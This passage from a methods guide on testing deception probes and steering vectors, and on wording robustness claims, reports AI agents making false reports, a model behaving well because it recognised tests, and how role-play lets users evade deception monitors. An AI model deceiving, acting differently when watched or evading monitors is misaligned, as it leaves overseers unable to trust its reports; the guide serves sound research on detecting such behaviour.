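The experiment has important limits, most of which Jayabahu acknowledges. The second probe trained on about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, which someone monitoring a model may not have. The system prompt also states the true value, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt. In a follow-up, the model had to work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe trained on both kinds of user again reached 1.000, but only in the later layers, and that model did not lie to rivals consistently. A probe trained on both kinds of user in the original game scored as low as 0.282 on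 the queue task without retraining, so training on two kinds of conversation had not made it a general detector of truth.

Other results point towards narrow training data. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of their ten datasets, nine reached at least 0.993 on held-out examples. The standard probe had scored only 0.374 on one of the ten. But a probe trained on a dataset can also learn that dataset's own shortcuts. Kumar found that probes for the 27B model scored 1.000 on each of three deception datasets when trained on that dataset, but as low as 0.147 when trained on a different one. High scores after retraining therefore show that the activations distinguish the labels, but not that the datasets share a signal for deception.

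A researcher can narrow down the cause of a failure in three steps:

1. Train a new probe on labelled examples from the setting where the old one failed, and test it on held-out examples from that setting. If it also fails, try other layers, other tokens and a non-linear probe before concluding that the information is missing.
2. If the new probe succeeds, train one probe on both settings, choosing examples that break the link between the property and likely shortcuts, as in the square-brackets test.
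3. Test that probe on a third setting that contributed nothing to its training.

Successfully decoding information with a probe does not show that the model uses that information, and a probe on a randomly initialised network may do nearly as well from the words alone.

Comparisons between settings should also include one probe that stays fixed. Jayabahu tried 14 versions of the system prompt on Llama-3.1-8B. With rivals, a single fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000, while probes retrained on allies for each version scored between 0.080 and 1.000. The retrained probes' scores alone might suggest that some prompts hide the truth. For one version, the retrained and fixed probes were both perfect on held-out conversations with allies, but with rivals the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986.

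### Detection at a low false-alarm rate

Even a high AUROC in the right setting may not be enough. AUROC is the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%. A monitor for rare events can use only the lowest of these rates, and the range from 0% to 1% has only a hundredth of the weight in the average. A probe that caught nothing at false-alarm rates below 1% and everything at higher rates would have an AUROC of 0.99.

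*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. The benchmark gives AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase, and puts them under pressure, for instance by making a tool fail. A language model then checks each agent's report against the record of its actions. The team trained a probe to detect explicit false claims and tested it on runs by Gemini agents, where it achieved an AUROC of 0.979.

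| False-alarm rate per honest turn | Share of deceptive runs detected |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

These detection rates are imprecise because the test included only 37 deceptive runs. The 18.9% rate is seven runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 34%. The 56.8% rate is 21 runs, with an interval of about 41% to 71%. Even so, most people would not expect a detector with an AUROC of 0.979 to miss four out of five deceptive runs at a 1% false-alarm rate.

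The two columns also use different units, because the team counted detections per run but set the false-alarm rate per turn. A run in the benchmark lasts 16 turns on average, so if false alarms occurred independently on 1% of turns, they would affect about 15% of honest runs of that length. The high AUROC implies that the real figure was lower, probably because the alarms clustered in a few runs. Anyone who has to review whole runs needs the false-alarm rate per run to be reported directly.

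Zhang and colleagues also replayed the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probe to its activations rather than to those of the agents that deceived. The result therefore shows that a second model's activations can help to detect a false report, but not that an agent's own activations reveal it.

### Rare attacks and the number of false alarms

The number of false alarms depends on how common the target is. Suppose a service receives one million messages, of which 100 are harmful. Its probe detects 90% of harmful messages and has a false-alarm rate of 1%:

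- It flags 0.90 × 100 = 90 harmful messages.
- It also flags 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000 harmless ones.

Fewer than 1% of the flagged messages are harmful. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, about 99% of the messages the same probe flagged would be harmful.

The example is close to what the Gemini probe achieved on short inputs. It caught 91% of short attacks, and its false-alarm rate was 0.7% on ordinary requests and 6.7% on harmless security questions. If 5% of harmless messages were security questions, the overall rate would be:

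(0.95 × 0.7%) + (0.05 × 6.7%) = 1.0%

On a platform for security professionals, where half the messages might be of that kind, the rate would rise to 3.7% with the same probe and threshold. A false-alarm rate therefore applies only to a stated mix of traffic.

One remedy is to use the probe as a first filter. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds, accepted the probe's decision when its score fell outside them, and sent everything in between to a language model. Sending about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower combined error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. In the invented example, a second check that kept 90% of the real attacks and 1% of the false alarms would leave 81 attacks and about 100 false alarms. A real second check would probably do worse, because the same messages can confuse both detectors. Flash flagged 14% of the harmless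 security questions, about twice as many as the probe.

Without a second check, the false-alarm rate in the example would have to fall to about 0.009% before half of the flagged messages were harmful. If a probe raises no false alarms on n independent harmless messages, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Confirming a rate of 0.009% would therefore require around 33,000 harmless messages from the traffic the probe will monitor, without a single false alarm.

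## Testing steering vectors on single inputs and in new settings

A steering vector changes the model's output, so when it fails it can push the model away from the intended behaviour, whereas a failed probe gives a wrong reading without affecting the output.

### Building and applying the vector

The most common recipe, contrastive activation addition, uses pairs of prompts that differ in the behaviour of interest. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives the example of a question that offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. One copy of the prompt ends with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with the letter of the patient one. The researcher runs both copies and stores one layer's activations at that letter. The steering vector v is the average difference over all the pairs:

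v = average of (activation with the behaviour − activation without it)

To steer the model, the researcher adds the vector to the same layer while the model generates text:

steered activation = original activation + λv

The strength λ scales the vector, and a negative λ reverses its direction. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and two pairs of prompts give the differences (2, −1) and (3, 1). The vector is their average, (2.5, 0), so a strength of 2 adds 5 to the first number and nothing to the second.

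Researchers usually test a steering vector on new multiple-choice questions. For each question, they measure the logit difference between the answer that shows the behaviour and the one that doesn't, with and without steering. If steering increases this difference, it has shifted the model toward the behaviour on that input.

### What the average hides

Suppose a vector shifts the logit difference by +3, +3, +2, −1 and −2 on five inputs. The average is +1, so a paper could report that the vector works, although it moves two of the five inputs in the wrong direction.

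Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to study this variation input by input, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested vectors for 40 datasets on two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. In several datasets, steering shifted the model's behaviour the wrong way on almost half of the inputs, about as many as with a vector unrelated to that behaviour.

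The answer labels explain some of these failures. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter went with the behaviour, so the vector could not simply stand for "A" or "B". But the models were often easier to steer when the intended answer had a particular letter, and that letter differed between datasets. In some datasets the labels accounted for much of the variation between inputs, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

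Braun ran similar tests on Llama-2-7B with 36 datasets from the same collection. Steering moved about a third of all inputs the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Braun also built vectors from seven types of prompt, some of which included instructions or worked examples, and no type clearly outperformed the others. The vectors tended to succeed on the same datasets, but the sets of inputs they moved the right way overlapped much less. Per-input results for one vector therefore can't replace a test of another, even if both target the same behaviour.

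A paper should report the size of the worst shifts as well as the share of inputs moved the wrong way, because a shift of −0.01 adds as much to that share as a shift of −3. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) does this for a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear). The average shift over 128 inputs was +4.23, but at least seven inputs moved by 1.5 or more in the wrong direction.

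### Predicting which behaviours will steer

Braun found two measurements of the training activations that predict how well a vector will work. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the vector and each pair's difference. In the two-number example, it is 0.92. The differences (2, 4) and (3, −4) produce the same vector, (2.5, 0), but their directional agreement is only 0.52.

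The other measurement is how well the vector separates the two groups of activations. It uses each activation's position along the vector's direction:

d′ = distance between the two group averages / typical standard deviation within a group

If the averages are 2 apart and the standard deviation is 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily.

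Among the 36 datasets, those with higher values on either measurement tended to have larger average steering effects and fewer inputs that moved in the wrong direction. Researchers can compute both measurements from stored activations alone, before doing any steering. The measurements predict how well steering will work for a behaviour, but they don't identify the individual inputs on which it will fail.

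Raising directional agreement may not make steering vectors more reliable either. Braun's prompts with instructions produced much higher agreement than the standard prompts, but the resulting vectors were no more reliable. This is probably because every pair contained the same contrasting instructions, which made the activation differences similar whether or not they captured the behaviour. It is therefore safer to compare agreement only between vectors built from the same type of prompt.

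*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) proposes a different repair, which removes from the vector the directions to which the model's behaviour is most sensitive. Researchers should judge any such repair by whether it reduces the number of new inputs on which steering shifts the model's behaviour the wrong way.

### Transfer across cues and datasets

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried to make models more open about what influenced their answers. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and it is "faithful" if it discloses the factors behind the answer. (Circuit faithfulness is a separate concept.) The team added a misleading cue to multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong option, and counted how often the model's reasoning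 mentioned the cue.

Their main vectors came from the difference between reasoning that mentioned the cue and reasoning that did not. They tested four cues, three question sets (BBH, GPQA and MMLU) and three models. Only the largest model, Gemma-3 12B, responded reliably. These are its results with the professor cue, when the team built and tested each vector on the same question set:

| Question set | Started mentioning the cue | Stopped mentioning it | Net change |
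|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 13% | 3% | +10 points |
| GPQA | 22% | 16% | +6 points |
| MMLU | 29% | 3% | +26 points |

On GPQA, a net change of six points conceals a change in 38% of the responses.

The team then applied vectors built in one setting to the others. A vector's effect in a new setting correlated strongly with the effect of the vector built in that setting (0.87 across cues and 0.97 across question sets), but only weakly with its own effect in the setting where it was built (0.11 and 0.22). A vector's effect therefore seemed to depend much more on the evaluation setting than on the training setting.

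The two high correlations are partly inflated, because both effects in each comparison were measured with the same questions and the same unsteered responses. When Nguyen and colleagues measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 across cues and 0.75 across question sets. Smaller samples also lower a correlation, so these figures are probably too low. The result for question sets is firmer, but it rests on only nine combinations of model and question set. One of them, Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, had a far larger effect than the rest and may account for much of the correlation.

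The team picked a layer separately for each training setting, so differences in layer may also explain part of the gap between the question sets in the table. They are less likely to explain the transfer result, because the team kept each vector at the same layer when moving it to a new setting.

Tan and colleagues also found that steering vectors transferred fairly well when they added text to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. If steering worked well on a dataset with ordinary prompts, it tended to work well with the changed prompts too (a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), although the effects were smaller on average. Transfer was somewhat worse when the unsteered model behaved differently in the two settings. This is a problem because people often want to steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

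The two studies differ on how much steering results depend on the model. Tan and colleagues found that mostly the same datasets were steerable in both models they tested, while Nguyen and colleagues found a reliable effect in only one of three. A claim about several models should therefore be tested on each of them.

### A null result in the training setting

With Qwen-3.5 9B, steering vectors built from BBH or MMLU questions had almost no effect on those same question sets. When Nguyen and colleagues applied them to GPQA, the model mentioned the cue slightly more often, an effect they would have missed by testing only on the original sets.

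This can happen because an effect depends on the setting as well as on the vector. As a rough model:

effect = quality of the vector × responsiveness of the setting

Suppose a vector has a quality of 0.9, and the responsiveness is 0 in the training setting and 0.2 in another. The effects are then 0 and 0.18. The null result in the training setting gives no information about the vector's quality, since even a perfect vector would have no effect there.

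The Qwen evidence is weak. Even the vector built from GPQA raised mentions of the professor cue on GPQA by only about five points. With 136 test questions, the 90% confidence interval runs from roughly −2 to +12 points. The example is a good reason to test a vector elsewhere before rejecting it, but it does not show that these vectors work.

A failed transfer needs the same caution. Tan and colleagues compare the transferred vector with one built in the new setting:

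relative steerability = effect in B of the vector built in A / effect in B of the vector built in B

If a vector transferred from setting A to setting B has an effect of 0.6, and a vector built in B has an effect of 0.8 there, the transferred vector keeps 75% of the achievable effect. If the vector built in B has no effect there, the ratio is meaningless, and the setting itself may be the reason the transferred vector fails. Tan and colleagues excluded cases where the vector built in the new setting had too little effect from their analysis of what predicts transfer.

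### Several strengths

Showing whether a steering vector's effect grows with its strength requires tests at several strengths. Tan and colleagues used seven, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line through the average logit differences. A positive slope means that the vector has the intended effect on average, and a negative slope means that it has the opposite effect. Luo and colleagues' vector passed a simple version of this check, since reversing it changed the average effect from +4.23 to −3.90.

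The steering strengths tested should include zero. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used a zero-strength run to detect differences between the software used for steering and the software that produced the original responses. Without that run, a researcher could mistake these differences for an effect of the vector.

Nguyen and colleagues tried steering strengths of 2.5, 5 and 7.5. The effect for Gemma-3 12B on MMLU stayed between +26 and +28 points, so the range of strengths was too narrow to show where the effect begins or levels off.

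Increasing a vector's strength is not a good way to fix inputs that resist steering. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. A strength of 8 shifted the logit difference on almost all of them, but the resulting text was often incoherent or off-topic.

### Random vectors of equal length

Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will disturb a model, so researchers usually compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer and tokens. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested steering vectors for classifying pneumonia on chest X-rays against 20 such controls. In one model, CheXOne, all three steering vectors produced changes within or near the random range. In another model, MedGemma, one vector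 clearly outperformed the controls.

A steering vector and a random vector of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts, because the model is more sensitive in some directions than in others. For small pushes, the change in its next-token probabilities is roughly proportional to the sensitivity times the square of the strength. If the model is four times as sensitive in the steering direction as in a random one, the random vector needs twice the strength to disturb it equally. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted each vector until it changed the model's predictions on neutral prompts by about the same amount.

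None of the 320 random directions matched the steering vector's average effect of 4.23, but one in twenty had an effect above 2.35, which is more than half as large.

Luo and colleagues also built stricter controls by reversing a random selection of the contrasting pairs before averaging them. Four of these 320 control vectors outperformed the real one, and the comparison narrowly missed the team's significance threshold (adjusted p = 0.016, threshold 0.01). But all four pointed in a similar direction to the real vector (cosine similarity above 0.80). Their better performance is therefore weak evidence that the real vector isn't specific to the behaviour, and a paper that uses this control should report how similar the controls are to the real vector.

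Nguyen and colleagues did not include random vectors in their planned comparisons, which is an important omission. On GPQA, two of their other construction methods produced vectors almost perpendicular to the main ones but with similar effects. The training setting and the strength also made little difference. Perhaps many directions make a model more open about cues, or almost any disturbance of that size does. A random control would help distinguish these explanations.

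### Option letters and free text

Multiple-choice scores can rise because a steering vector pushes the model towards a particular letter rather than towards the meaning assigned to it. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions about social norms in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then kept the vectors fixed and changed what the letters meant. The table shows the average shift towards the original letter and towards the intended meaning, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of equal length.

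| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Shift towards the letter | Shift towards the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (unchanged) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The original test could not distinguish whether the vectors followed the letter or the meaning of an answer. With new labels, most of the effect followed the letter, and in two cases the vector pushed the model away from the intended meaning. But on another dataset of social judgements, the vectors mainly followed the meaning. Randomising the letters when constructing the vectors, as Tan and colleagues did, removes the most obvious reason for a vector to follow the letter.

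Free-text answers avoid option letters. Gao and colleagues collected 918 responses from Llama-2 models steered for hallucination, refusal or sycophancy, and found that multiple-choice and free-text tests could support different conclusions. Luo and colleagues had three raters judge free-text answers. The ratings supported an improvement in factual correction for a DeepSeek model but not for Qwen3-14B, even though Qwen's forced-choice scores had shifted by a large amount on average. An automatic judge failed its accuracy check in the same study, so researchers who use a model to grade free text should first compare its grades with human ones.

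### Side effects

Nguyen and colleagues found that steering changed accuracy only slightly in most settings. The largest drop they reported was seven points, for Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, where steering also had its largest benefit. The share of looping or incoherent responses rose by two to three points on average.

Neither figure is a good measure of general ability. All the test questions contained a misleading cue, so the accuracy figure does not measure how steering affects accuracy on ordinary questions. The team had also excluded questions on which the unsteered model's response was incoherent, so the share of incoherent responses was almost certain to rise.

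They did check whether steering made the model follow the cues more often. On MMLU, Gemma-3 12B chose the cued option in 32% of cases without steering and 35% with it. Among those cases, the share in which the reasoning left out the cue fell from 31% to 5%, as intended. On GPQA, that share fell only from 39% to 37%, although mentions of the cue rose by six percentage points overall. Most of the additional mentions seem to have come in responses that had not followed the cue, so they are poor evidence of more faithful reasoning.

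A fuller check would compare the steered and unsteered models on ordinary questions unrelated to the target behaviour, using the same steering strength as in the main result. Steering with random vectors on the same questions would show how much of any drop in performance comes from disturbing the model at all.

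## Deciding what the tests allow one to claim

Authors and reviewers need to agree on which failures count against a robustness claim, because almost any method will fail if the conditions change enough. A steering vector that works in English and French may fail in Welsh, and one that works in all three will probably produce nonsense at a hundred times its usual strength. Counting every failure would rule out all robustness claims, but letting researchers dismiss any failure as an unfair test would make their claims impossible to disprove.

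### Three standards

| Standard | Failures that count | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated range | Those in the conditions the claim names | Checking whether a published claim is true | Authors can pass by naming very few conditions |
| Intended use | Those in conditions the method will meet in practice | Deciding whether to use the method | The conditions of use may change or be unknown |
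| Worst case | Any that an adversarial search can find | Settings where someone is trying to cause a failure | It can reject sound explanations, and the result depends on the search |

If a deception probe works on short questions but fails in role-play, a claim limited to short questions is still true. A bank might use the probe in its customer chats if customers rarely ask for role-play. A company that expects users to try to evade the probe should not use it, because any user can start a role-play with one sentence.

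Every paper should meet the stated-range standard, because a paper that fails it contains a false claim. The other two standards concern whether the method is good enough for a purpose, and they apply when authors recommend a use or promise security. A reviewer can therefore accept a paper whose probe fails in role-play, as long as the authors do not claim or imply that the probe works there.

### When the adversary is too strong

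The worst-case standard can reject explanations that most researchers would accept, even though it looks like the safest choice. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, when they split the weights of a small language model into about 10,000 working pieces. A second network predicts which pieces the model needs for each token, on average 205. The claim is that researchers can remove the other pieces without changing the output.

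The team requires this to hold for every combination of unneeded pieces, including partial removals. Each piece keeps a fraction m of its strength:

m = g + (1 − g)r

Here g is the piece's predicted importance, from 0 to 1, and r is a value from 0 to 1 that an adversary chooses. A piece with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength, while the adversary can set a piece with an importance of 0 to any strength from zero to full.

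Removing all the unneeded pieces at once would be a much weaker test. If piece A adds 5 to a score and piece B subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, although the model uses both. Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a worthless decomposition that would pass the weaker test. Someone could invent one piece for each training text that reproduces the model's output on that text alone, then add a leftover piece so that the total equals the original weights. Keeping only the matching piece would always give the right output, but the pieces would be a lookup table and would not explain how the model works. The stricter test rejects this decomposition because leaving in some of the other pieces would make the output wrong.

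The stricter test also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of pieces explains the output on one text and another set explains it on a second text, the two sets together should explain the output on both.

But an adversary with complete freedom can also exploit noise. In some theoretical models, a network contains more circuits than neurons and uses only a few at a time, while each idle circuit adds a little interference. Suppose the active circuits add 10 to a score, and 10,000 idle circuits each add either 0.01 or −0.01 at random:

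- With all the idle circuits in place, most of the interference cancels and the total is typically about 1 in either direction.
- Removing a random half of the idle circuits typically changes the score by about 0.7.
- Removing only the circuits with negative interference leaves about 5,000 × 0.01 = 50, which swamps the 10 from the active circuits.

The list of active circuits explained the score well, yet it fails the worst-case test. In this example, random interference grows with the square root of the number of idle circuits, while worst-case interference grows in proportion to the number itself. The test would therefore be harder to pass for larger networks, even if the explanations were equally good.

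Bushnaq and colleagues limit the adversary by making it use the same removals on a batch of texts. The noise differs from text to text, so removals tuned to one text have little effect on others. In the example, an adversary that had to use one set of removals for 128 texts could produce average interference of only about 3.5 per text. It could still expose a piece that the decomposition wrongly marks as unneeded on many texts.

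Even with this limit, the adversary broke the real decomposition when it searched for long enough. The table shows the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from the original ones:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. Noise is a less convincing explanation here, because the adversary had to use the same removals on 128 texts. Bushnaq and colleagues think a substantially more robust decomposition is achievable.

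The table also shows why a worst-case result should be reported with its search budget. A team that stopped at 20 steps would have reported 0.83 and had no reason to expect 40.2. Random removals would have been even more reassuring, since they raised the model's average prediction loss only from 2.71 to 2.84. A search that finds no failure doesn't rule out failures that a longer or different search might find.

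Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which removals people will realistically make, and on which texts. For example, someone who wants a model to forget some biology would remove pieces that matter in biology texts. That choice is very unlikely to match the noise in a text about cooking, and if it did, the damage would probably be limited to that text. They also concede that idle circuits are slightly involved in the output, so an explanation that omits them is mostly but not completely faithful.

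The intended-use standard, with adversarial search as an additional stress test, makes sense when people choose the removals for reasons unrelated to the noise. It is less reassuring when optimisation determines them. For instance, if a developer trains a model to avoid setting off a probe, training may lead the model to the rare cases that random testing misses, which makes the worst case part of the intended use.

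### Judging a method by its usefulness

Google DeepMind's interpretability team puts even more weight on practical use. In late 2025, Nanda and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now measures progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models that stand in for a goal nobody can yet test directly. Success on a good proxy task would make researchers more confident that they were approaching the real goal.

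The team's experience with SAEs was one reason for the change. The team spent much of 2024 on them and found designs with lower reconstruction error, but could not tell what a lower error meant for any practical purpose. It learned more when it tested a prediction that probes built on a few SAE features would generalise better to new kinds of data, and found that they mostly did not.

The team's main example of useful work comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model misbehaved in 0% of the tests, but largely because it was good at recognising them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector was useful even if nobody could say exactly what it represented. But the result applies only to one model and one set of tests. It also does not establish that the true rate of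 misbehaviour is 8%, because steering only partly removed the recognition.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it depends on something that also holds beyond the task. The evidence has to rule out explanations under which a method would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. Nanda and colleagues themselves give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep asking how a proxy could diverge from the goal and what happens on different data.

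Both sides cite the disappointing SAE probes. Nanda and colleagues take the result to show that a proxy task can correct a mistaken hope, while Joshi and colleagues take it to show that the training data had not determined which features should generalise. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to work out in advance when the data does determine this, so that they can predict failures.

When researchers can test a method in the setting where they will use it, doing so is simpler and more convincing than a theoretical argument that it should work there. The case for a theoretical argument is stronger when they can't run that test. Nanda and colleagues expect future models to differ from today's in many ways, so they can rarely test the real goal. Success on another current model is only indirect evidence, and researchers also need a reason to think that whatever made the method work will still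 be present in future models. In either case, "it works on the proxy task" is a claim about particular models and data, which researchers should name.

### What a run of passes shows

A paper may report that a method passed in every condition tested. How strong a robustness claim this supports depends on how many conditions there were and how the researchers chose them.

If a method fails in a share p of all conditions, the chance of seeing no failures in n randomly drawn conditions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence:

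p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Random conditions tested, with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even 20 passes in a row are compatible with failure in as many as about 14% of conditions. With one failure in 20, that upper limit rises to about 22%.

The calculation gives a valid limit only if the researchers draw the conditions at random from a defined list, however many they test. Suppose a product supports 200 languages and a probe fails in the 60 with the least training text. A random sample of 20 languages would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing all 60. But a researcher who chose the 20 languages with the most training text would see no failures, even though the probe fails in 30% of the supported languages.

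The conditions also have to be reasonably independent. Twenty rewordings of one template may succeed or fail together, in which case they provide little more information than a single condition.

Tests on hand-picked conditions can still be good evidence if the researchers choose the conditions most likely to cause a failure. A probe that passes in role-play, on very long inputs and in a language with little training text has passed a harder test than one that passes on 20 paraphrases. However, these results can't be used to estimate the percentage of all conditions in which the probe works. Researchers will usually have to hand-pick conditions, because nobody has a complete list of prompt styles or tasks to sample from at random. They should then list what they tested and explain why they chose it.

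Even a properly calculated limit doesn't measure how bad the failures are, and it gives little assurance against an attacker who is looking for one.

### Reading a published robustness statement

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) make a more careful robustness statement than most. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, each to follow a hidden rule such as "say yes if the car is used". An AI agent saw ten of a copy's decisions and had to predict others. Some agents also received the output of one interpretability tool. Relevance patching (RelP), the tool with the best average result, estimates how much each input field, such as a car's price or colour, contributed to the decision.

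The copies made decisions in three scenarios: buying a car, choosing a film and violating a safety policy. Each agent's accuracy varied by less than five percentage points between scenarios. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the results are "robust to the surface-level framing of the decision problem". These are some of the results for copies that had no training in explaining their decisions, with 90% confidence intervals:

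| Agent's information | Car | Film | Policy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions and RelP | 80.6% ± 3.7 | 77.0% ± 3.7 | 81.4% ± 3.4 | 4.4 points |
| Ten decisions and plain gradients | 76.7% ± 3.9 | 76.3% ± 3.9 | 80.5% ± 3.7 | 4.2 points |
| Ten decisions only | 74.4% ± 4.2 | 73.6% ± 4.0 | 76.8% ± 4.0 | 3.2 points |

The spread describes these samples and does not establish that the true differences are below five points. For RelP, the gap between the film and policy scenarios is 4.4 points. Both scores are uncertain, so the margin of error on the gap is:

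√(3.7² + 3.4²) ≈ 5.0 points

The true gap could therefore be anywhere from about −0.6 to 9.4 points. Even if the two measured scores had been identical, the study could barely have ruled out a five-point gap.

A better test of robustness is whether RelP keeps its advantage over seeing only the ten decisions. Its lead was 6.2 points for cars, 3.4 for films and 4.6 for policy violations. An interval for the lead would be more useful to report than the separate intervals. It would probably also be narrower than they suggest, because all the agents worked from the same decisions by the same copies.

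Zhong and colleagues also varied the text format in the car scenario, using copies trained to explain their decisions honestly, misleadingly or not at all. RelP's lead ranged from 1.1 to 6.3 points across the nine combinations. Plain gradients, a simpler tool of the same family, beat RelP in four of them. So the claim that this family of tools helps is better supported than the claim that RelP is the best of them, or any claim about the size of its lead. With three decisions to learn from instead of ten, RelP's lead grew to about 10 points for copies that gave no explanation or a misleading one, so the number of examples seems to affect the lead more than the scenario does.

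All three scenarios share one small model, ten labelled fields, yes-or-no answers and artificial rules. "Surface-level framing" fairly describes what changed between them. A later paper would overstate the result by citing it as robustness across domains. The authors also warn that success on their benchmark does not guarantee success on harder tasks.

*Pando* also argues that the tools that failed here, including SAEs and circuit tracing, are unlikely to solve harder problems if they can't handle such a simple one. That is plausible, but negative results also have limited scope. In this benchmark, the input states every field that matters to the decision. *Pando* does not test whether an SAE can help an auditor find a concept that the input never mentions.

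### An invented report from start to finish

Suppose a team builds a deception probe for one model using short English questions. Before testing, the team decides to accept a drop in AUROC of up to 0.10. It then tests the probe on 200 honest and 200 deceptive examples in each condition. The intervals are approximate 95% confidence intervals.

| Condition | AUROC | Interval | Loss | Within 0.10? |
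|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (short English questions) | 0.98 | 0.97–0.99 | | |
| Paraphrased | 0.95 | 0.93–0.97 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Translated into Spanish | 0.91 | 0.88–0.94 | 0.07 | Yes, narrowly |
| Long inputs | 0.74 | 0.69–0.79 | 0.24 | No |
| Role-play | 0.58 | 0.52–0.64 | 0.40 | No |

An overstated abstract would read, "Our probe detects deception with an AUROC of up to 0.98 and is robust across five diverse conditions." The probe did score 0.98, and the team did test five conditions, but the probe failed in two of them. A reader would assume it worked in all five.

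Reporting the average instead of the best score can still mislead readers. The sentence "Our probe achieves an average AUROC of 0.83 across five conditions" is arithmetically correct, but the probe did not score close to 0.83 in any condition. Someone applying it to short English questions would expect too little from it, and someone applying it to role-play would expect far too much. The average also depends on which conditions are included. Without role-play it would rise to 0.90, and neither average gives the false-alarm rate.

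An accurate abstract is slightly longer: "On short English questions, the probe separated honest from deceptive answers with an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC fell by 0.03 on paraphrases and 0.07 on Spanish translations, both within our planned tolerance of 0.10. It fell by more than this tolerance on long inputs (to 0.74) and in role-play (to 0.58). We tested one model and did not search for adversarial inputs."

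This version refers only to "Spanish translations" because one language is poor evidence about others. Even the Spanish result passes only narrowly, and the body of the paper should include that the true loss could be slightly more than 0.10, given the uncertainty in both scores.

Whether the probe is good enough depends on how it will be used. A company that monitors short customer messages in English and Spanish might reasonably test it on its own messages next. It is the wrong choice for monitoring an AI agent that produces long transcripts. If users want to avoid detection, 0.58 is the best score to expect, because they can choose role-play and may find something that lowers the score further.

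The team may want to respond to the failures by limiting the claim to short inputs without role-play. This is legitimate if the team reports the failures and says it narrowed the claim after seeing them. But the remaining conditions are the ones that happened to score well, so the team should test them again on fresh examples.

### A checklist for authors and reviewers

Authors should:

- write down the measure, the range of conditions, the tolerance and a minimum score before seeing the results
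- say whether they drew the conditions at random, and from what list, or chose them by hand
- give the score, interval and number of examples for every condition, including the failures
- run the baseline in every condition and report the method's lead over it
- describe any adversarial search, including what it could change, and give results for several search budgets
- put the worst result within the intended use in the abstract
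- say if they narrowed the claim after seeing the results, and retest the narrower claim on new data.

Reviewers should:

- replace the word "robust" with the list of conditions tested, and see whether the claim still sounds as strong
- check whether the intervals rule out a loss larger than the tolerance
- think of the condition most likely to cause a failure in the intended use, and check that the authors tested it
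- compare the abstract with the weakest result in the tables
- accept failures outside the stated range, as long as the title, abstract and conclusion stay within it.
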